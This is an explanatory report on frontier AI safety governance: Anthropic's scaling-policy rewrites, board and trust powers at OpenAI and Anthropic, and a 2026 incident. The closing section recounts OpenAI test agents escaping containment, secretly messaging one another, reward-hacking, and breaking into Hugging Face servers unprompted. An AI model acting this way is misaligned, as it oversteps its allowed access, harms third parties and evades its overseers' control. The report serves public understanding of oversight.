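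The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had also made the rules easier to meet beforehand. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also dropped the factor-of-six buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Its reasons were sensible enough: three months left too little time for thorough testing, and nobody knew how to measure such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists some lapses under the original rules, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The company considered the risk from all of them minimal.

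On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had a model at the level below. Under that promise, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it reached ASL-3, which it did less than two months later.

Anthropic made the last change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or against any insiders controlled by a foreign state. Until then Anthropic had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to make this possible than theft of the model.

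That argument is flawed because one employee who copied the weights and posted them online would give many people an unguarded model at once. In the FBI's account, the anthrax letters also involved a sophisticated insider, who needed no help from a foreign state. Anthropic may be right that the filters were the weaker point in May 2025, which would justify fixing them first, but insiders would still be a danger. The same version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

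Changes like these tend to come when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, shortly before it released Mythos 5, whose rating was a close call. A company may change a rule at that point because applying it has shown that it doesn't make sense, or because following it has become burdensome. An outsider can't tell which reason was decisive.

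### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic recommends the second set of measures to the industry but won't commit to following them alone.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the two lists are close. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the standard it recommends to others. The lists differ much more for novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19. If a model could help an expert team make such a weapon, Anthropic thinks the developer should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research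 organization. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of requests, study the likeliest routes to such weapons and advise policymakers. It doesn't promise to stop if these steps fall short of its recommendation.

The new version also introduced a safety roadmap and Risk Reports. Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals and not "hard commitments". It publishes the Risk Reports every three to six months and has to explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public couldn't judge the conclusions.

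Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. Both depend on "highly capable" models, which in practice it defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
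- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

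Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The industry now looks much like that, and the race model predicts the strongest pressure to cut corners under those conditions. Anthropic treated doubt about Claude Opus 4 as a reason to add safeguards, but under version 3.0, doubt about competitors means that neither commitment applies, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before it has to delay.

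Both commitments also depend on a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model could help experts make a novel pathogen without being "highly capable" in this sense, and Anthropic would then have no duty to delay. If "highly capable" refers to the AI research threshold that the company said in November it had met, whether it must delay now depends on what it can prove about its competitors. It would struggle to show that OpenAI is far behind, and even more to show that all its competitors are careful enough.

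In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, version 3.4, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and leaves the two conditions unchanged. Any company is free to pause, so the addition indicates something about Anthropic's intentions but creates no new duty. The company updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

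### The reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but better models come out before such trials finish. Second, it said Washington had turned against regulation. Third, it thought it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing RAND's view that the highest level of security isn't currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

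The third reason is the strongest. A company that promises to wait until it can protect its weights from a determined state may in effect be promising to quit, if it can't achieve that protection. Anthropic said it could have made ASL-4 easy enough to pass, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Doing that quietly would indeed have been worse than openly dropping the promise.

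But Anthropic could have made one of its arguments in 2023. It already knew then that it had competitors and that some of them might be less careful, and it had written a footnote refusing to use them as an excuse. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that keeping it would become difficult, which is the case people usually want a promise to cover.

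Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image is an odd choice, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

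Sarah Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies. In the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she says that under the old pledge, if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's later list of reasons to doubt the company, which includes the new version of the pledge. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

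GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers it better for a company to be honest about what it can do alone, but raises the concern that others will use the change to weaken their own commitments. That concern seems right. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy, and a retreat by the company that started the practice gives them an easy excuse to weaken theirs.

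OpenAI had already added its own escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

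OpenAI's clause is narrower in one way, since it takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic can go ahead because it expects a rival to. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions have been met. One careless release could also loosen the rules at both companies without either breaking a promise. If a third company releases a dangerous model with weak filters, OpenAI may then relax its requirements, and Anthropic can no longer say that all its competitors are careful, so its duty to match them lapses.

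### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to put it on general sale. That decision looks like the kind of restraint it had stopped promising. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

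The policy's list of dangerous abilities did not require this decision, since the thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. Because Anthropic acted voluntarily, the decision is better evidence of good intentions than the ASL-3 safeguards are, but weaker evidence that the rules matter.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of Anthropic's calls to slow down, quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

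The cost in sales is harder to see. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, although its best model, Mythos, was not on general sale for most of the quarter. Revenue might have grown faster if it had been, or Anthropic might not have had enough chips to run such a large model for everyone. Anthropic could also still use the model for its own research.

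The company also benefited, working closely with some of the world's largest software buyers and getting months of publicity for a product that most people couldn't buy. Amodei has cited the delay, along with aggressive filtering of biology requests, as proof that Anthropic makes real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

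Companies often do the right thing for mixed reasons, so none of this makes the decision a sham. The timing is more awkward. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic had Mythos in February, the month it withdrew the promise to pause, so it may already have had an early version of its most dangerous model when it rewrote its rules. If so, it saw the danger clearly enough to restrict the model and still preferred to be free to decide case by case.

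### Asking everyone to slow down

In the summer of 2026, the debate turned to a joint slowdown. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic pledged in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". In July, AI company employees argued for joint restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

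Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" days later. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and countries to cooperate. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk echoed the call to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

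The share prospectus, made public on 26 October, gives a better idea of what Anthropic would do by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a commitment to accept the embedded evaluators on its own, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. He also finds that the business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan is hard to reconcile with a wish to slow down, unless someone makes the rivals slow down too.

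Anthropic also lists as a risk to shareholders that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In 2023 it had promised to stop in that situation. The prospectus also warns that safety has to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. About 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is a small share for a company that thinks its products might end humanity, though the figure isn't damning by itself, since some safety work needs few chips.

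In 2023 Anthropic promised to keep a pause affordable. The governance rules in version 3.0 contain no equivalent promise, and a pause has become more expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twice the minimum figure of $417 billion. But Anthropic could still sell existing models during a training pause, and he counts $131 billion on hand. It could easily afford to stop for a few months. A two-year pause would be much harder to afford because its revenue depends so heavily on new models.

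There is some evidence of unilateral restraint. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights. This seems to be the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November. He added that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. He wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, about five times as long, on every frontier lab.

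Cynics see these calls as marketing, or as a way to use the law to protect the leading companies. A compulsory wait would apply to everyone, so those companies would probably keep their lead, and under Amodei's proposal they could keep selling the new model while they waited to use it for research. Tech Trenches adds that the delay was listed as a risk in the prospectus and then presented to the public as leadership. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may have had little effect on the price.

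But a sincere company would make the same request. If slowing down alone mostly helps the least careful competitor, a company that is truly frightened should want a law that binds them all. The request is therefore weak evidence about motives. Sacrifices made before any law exists are better evidence, and Anthropic's record on these is mixed. It gave up months of its lead with Mythos and some weeks of training in the autumn, but it also withdrew the one promise that would have forced it to stop. OpenAI has paused training too, after its agents broke out of their test systems. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for the researcher's resignation, since there was no raise to be gained by quitting.

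Anthropic supplied the dates of the November delay, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to start training and what counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Much research makes models both safer and more capable. Evaluators inside the company could check some of this if they had access to its training schedules and computing records. Until then, the strongest outside check on the claimed delay is securities law, because shareholders can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, though people relying on the pause for their safety have no comparable right.

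## Who can overrule management at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must also weigh the public's interests. Shareholders can sue the directors for failing to do so, as well as over a false prospectus. An outside charity chooses all of OpenAI's directors, and an outside trust chooses most of Anthropic's. In principle, somebody can therefore overrule the chief executive at either company. OpenAI's board tried in 2023 by firing Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within a week.

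### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors in an ordinary company. Directors are also often paid partly in shares, which gives them another reason to put profit first. Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 to give directors more freedom. A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus from two days before the listing, states the company's public benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

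The law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. Suppose directors learn that a new model might help a skilled team make a pathogen, and that a three-month delay would cost $5 billion. If they study the question and have no personal conflict of interest, they may either delay or release the model, because the law protects any such decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. They would have a good defense against angry investors either way. Since 2020 the law has specified that owning the company's shares isn't a conflict by itself.

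People harmed by the company can't sue its directors for striking the balance badly, because the directors owe the general public no duty under this law. Stockholders can sue, but only with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $30 billion. After the listing, a shareholder needed only about 24,000 shares at the $83 offer price that Protos reported. That makes suing much easier, but most people with $2 million of Anthropic stock presumably want the company to grow, and a court could take longer to decide the case than Anthropic takes to release its next model.

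A PBC must also tell its stockholders at least every two years how it has served the public benefit. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic's disclosures for describing effort instead of results. He wants the company to publish a separate statement of how its products could harm everyone else. A company can stop being a PBC if its board and the holders of a majority of its voting stock agree, unless its charter requires more. PBC status allows a board to be cautious, but whether it is depends largely on who chooses the directors.

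### How OpenAI's board lost to Sam Altman

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, and its directors' only duty was to its mission of making AI that benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computers it wanted, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment. OpenAI capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before their profits. Microsoft had still committed about $13 billion by 2023.

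On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. They didn't need anyone else's consent, and Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

The board controlled OpenAI's accounts and model weights, but it couldn't make anybody work there. Staff held equity, and many of them stood to make money from a pending share sale that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, offered Altman a new laboratory and offered jobs to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman.

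By then the directors had little hope of keeping OpenAI going without Altman. If they refused to reinstate him, he and most of the staff could continue the same work inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no say. Altman came back after five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

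The dispute may not have been about safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the board, and that concerns about product safety weren't the cause. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. If the law firm is right, the episode is weak evidence about whether a board would stop dangerous work, though it still clearly shows what can happen when a board dismisses a popular chief executive without the staff's support.

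Fried and Reiter call directors like these "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can override investors. The usual worry is that guardians will give in to money, but Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much, and hurt both the investors and their own cause. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it wouldn't renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

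Two failures are a small sample, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 20 years before it broke down. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. But later events at OpenAI support Fried and Reiter's argument. Jan Leike, who helped lead its safety work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fried and Reiter note that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Under the race model described earlier, more competitors would increase the danger.

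### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

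The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It can get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. OpenAI abolished the caps on returns, which made its shares more attractive to investors but ended the foundation's claim on profits above the caps. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

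The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan in return for several commitments. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than PBC law, which would let them weigh one against the other. The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can require precautions and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings without being a member. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes at the company.

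Investors would find OpenAI's guardians hard to remove. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI tried to curb the guardians' power in 2025, and that this was difficult because the company began as a nonprofit supervised by two states. That difficulty is an advantage for anyone who wants it to be possible to stop a company. A startup that had never been a charity wouldn't have needed the attorneys general to agree to such a change.

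The boards of OpenAI's foundation and company have mostly the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company, including Altman. If the company's board approved a dangerous release, the foundation's board would have to overrule a decision that most of its own members had just made. The commitments gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, counting Kolter, who weren't on the company's board, which still allows a large overlap.

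The foundation also has a conflict of interest in supervising OpenAI, because its stake gives it more money, including for charity, when the company grows. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of its own safety standards, so the episode is little guide to what would happen if the committee gave an order that Altman opposed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI but designed their company differently. During OpenAI's crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes her and reports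 that the trust at the time elected one of Anthropic's five directors.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) now has the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. It holds this right through a single Class T share, which has no economic rights and no expiry date. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October, when the fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national-security think tank. Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists advising the government on national security.

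The trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes them more independent of their company's growth than OpenAI's foundation is of OpenAI's. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair judging by the trustees' careers. A former central banker knows a lot about institutions under pressure, but he would need someone else to assess a virology test.

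The trustees' powers are also narrow. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who disliked a decision would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But an ordinary board committee has only the powers that the board gives it, while OpenAI's committee has a power that two attorneys general insisted on. Fan and Nguyen, legal scholars who compared governance at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require AI startups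 to have a board-level safety committee, which would at least stop boards from abolishing theirs.

Critics have long worried about who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original arrangement, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, presented the trust as an innovative way to help AI develop safely. The lawyers called the stockholders' power a "failsafe", in a passage that *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the voting thresholds in the company's charter and described finding nothing worse there as slightly good news. Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch". They think it may explain why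 Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's, but that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no economic rights and carry votes only on limited matters. If he is right, insiders can now overrule the trust without outside investors. Impatient investors would have trouble removing the trustees, which favors caution, but the trust is less secure against Amodei himself because his co-founders and staff could help him overrule it.

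### The founders' share and the public's

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the listing. Before the prospectus came out, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them extra votes to help insulate them from shareholder pressure.

The extra votes come from a single Class F share, held by Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which come from the ordinary shares that the public can buy. Each founder also owns Class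 A shares carrying another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven have about 61%.

The founders' control could last a long time. According to Mint, a founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep a say in the Class F vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80%, which they can do without losing control. The Class F share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. In the extreme case, only three would remain, and any two of them, who might together own about 0.1% of the Class A shares, could direct the 50.1%.

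Public shareholders have very little formal power until the Class F share lapses. The prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. They can sell their shares, and sue if they own enough. Their votes decide the result only if the founders deadlock. Even after the Class F share lapses, the trust will elect most of the board, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders couldn't replace the other directors all at once.

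Extra votes for insiders are common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors have accepted worse terms from founders who promised only growth. Anthropic's unusual feature is the trust, which keeps the founders from choosing the whole board. The trust also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

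Whether the Class F share makes Anthropic safer depends on how the founders use it. It would protect them if they gave up profits for safety, and the prospectus warns investors that decisions may conflict with the company's financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But the share would protect them just as well if they took a risk that most shareholders thought reckless. The founders may be trustworthy today, but the share could keep its votes for decades, and they could change in that time.

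### The computing bills

If a board ordered a halt, the company would still have to pay for the computing it had committed to buy. Financial Express, citing a revised prospectus, reports that by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, substantially all of it for computing. Barron's, in an article carried by Mint, puts long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, and separately counts another $150 billion to $175 billion of contracts without fixed amounts. Other press figures are as low as $518 billion, presumably because some reporters counted fewer of the contracts.

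Half of $900.9 billion, spread over the 51 months from October 2026 to the end of 2030, is about $106 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about $68 billion at an annual rate, and its operating loss was $567 million. The bills probably start below the average and rise later, but management says revenue still has to grow rapidly to cover them.

Six months of bills at the average rate would come to about $53 billion. Anthropic could cover that from the $131 billion it already had, even if it earned nothing, and Protos reported that the offering could bring in about $117 billion more after costs. The chips could still serve existing customers or run safety experiments. A chief executive who said the company couldn't afford six months would be exaggerating.

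The effect on growth is harder to dismiss, because new models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and it would have none after a six-month halt. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of revenue and may cut their spending. Anthropic signed its computing contracts expecting rapid growth, so if the halt slowed growth, the company could run short of money years later, when the larger bills came due.

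Some of the suppliers also own part of Anthropic, or planned to after the listing. They would want their bills paid and their shares to rise, and a long halt would threaten both. Most strategic partners hold shares that generally carry no votes, but Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for computing and can hardly ignore them. Microsoft didn't have a seat on OpenAI's board in 2023 either.

### When the chief executive refuses a six-month halt

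Suppose the safety staff at one of these companies conclude that a new model could help experts make a novel pathogen. They ask for a six-month pause on new releases and on training more capable models, and the chief executive refuses.

At OpenAI, the staff would go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. If the committee agreed with them, it could order the company to hold back the model, even if Altman and the shareholders objected. Its power to stop training is less certain, because the commitments specifically mention halting releases. The committee would have to argue that halting training was one of the other precautions it could require, and Altman could dispute that.

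The company's board could settle the dispute by ordering Altman to stop training, and could dismiss him if he didn't. On a question like this, the directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders. If they backed him anyway, the foundation's board could replace them, though most of its members might also be company directors. Either attorney general could go to court if the directors had broken their commitments, for example by letting profit decide the matter. Proving that they had might easily take longer than the six months.

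If the committee delayed a release, OpenAI's staff might threaten to leave, as they did in 2023 when the board dismissed Altman. But the committee would not have to dismiss anybody, so employees would keep their jobs, shares and chief executive. Far fewer of them would walk out over a six-month delay than over Altman's dismissal, and a rival that hired them would still have to build the model.

At Anthropic, the staff would need to persuade a majority of the board. The directors elected by the trust could outvote Dario and Daniela Amodei if the trust had filled all its seats. If these directors refused to act, the trustees could remove them and elect others who favored the halt, without asking the founders or the public. The new board could then order the halt and replace Dario Amodei if he still refused. These formal powers make Anthropic's trust stronger than its critics have suggested,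 provided the trustees are willing to replace directors over a technical judgment they can't check themselves.

Amodei's best response would be to challenge the trust. Controlling the Class F share wouldn't be enough by itself, because that share can't elect the trust's directors. But if Mowshowitz is right, Amodei could win with the support of three other founders and enough employees. Four founders who sided with the safety staff couldn't use the share to force a halt directly either, because stockholders elect directors and don't normally run the company.

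The employees could therefore decide the matter. In 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's staff might not, especially if colleagues they respected had asked for the halt. Some employees took the job because they worry about this kind of model, but many also hold shares. Public shareholders couldn't vote to prevent the halt, but they could sell as soon as they heard about it, and the price would fall while the employees were still deciding.

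## Break-ins by the companies' own AI agents, and the security of model weights

A board can order a halt only if someone in the company notices the danger and reports it. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI staff saw repeated signs that AI agents were getting out of the systems meant to contain them, but the work continued. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. On the weekend of 11 July, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers.

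OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. It had turned off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody had told them to carry out.

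The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had reached it, so the break-in didn't improve their score.

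None of these incidents involved a pathogen. But OpenAI rates its best models High in biology and Critical in cyber, and a company that loses track of what its models are doing on its own computers does not have secure control of them, in biology or any other field.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's own timeline is the best evidence against it. In late May, agents in training runs reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this, as well as an agent using the improvised message board.

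On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were passing messages through an internal software service. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the service out. The next day staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told the supplier about a flaw. They restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

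The decision of 27 June may have looked reasonable at the time, because a test in which models attack software will set off security alerts, and whoever is on call at a weekend has to guess which ones matter. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research system, and it gave itself two days to understand why. OpenAI fixed the fault it had found and carried on, whereas high-reliability organizations, such as well-run nuclear plants, treat a small anomaly as a possible sign of a larger problem.

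Part of the trouble was that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although a team had seen it in May and responders had described it in June. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the board, which removed the most obvious evidence. The three main alerts all came on weekends, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

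The training records also contained warning signs that nobody had recognized. After the attack, OpenAI went back through the models' written reasoning and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training had sometimes rewarded such cheating. The test itself made matters worse. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and its creators have said that some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Taking out the tasks that nobody could solve, or giving the agents a way to quit, might have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

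### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged it, and made it public on 16 July (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it.

The company that was attacked first tried to use commercial frontier models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. OpenAI had turned off the same kind of safeguards for its own test.

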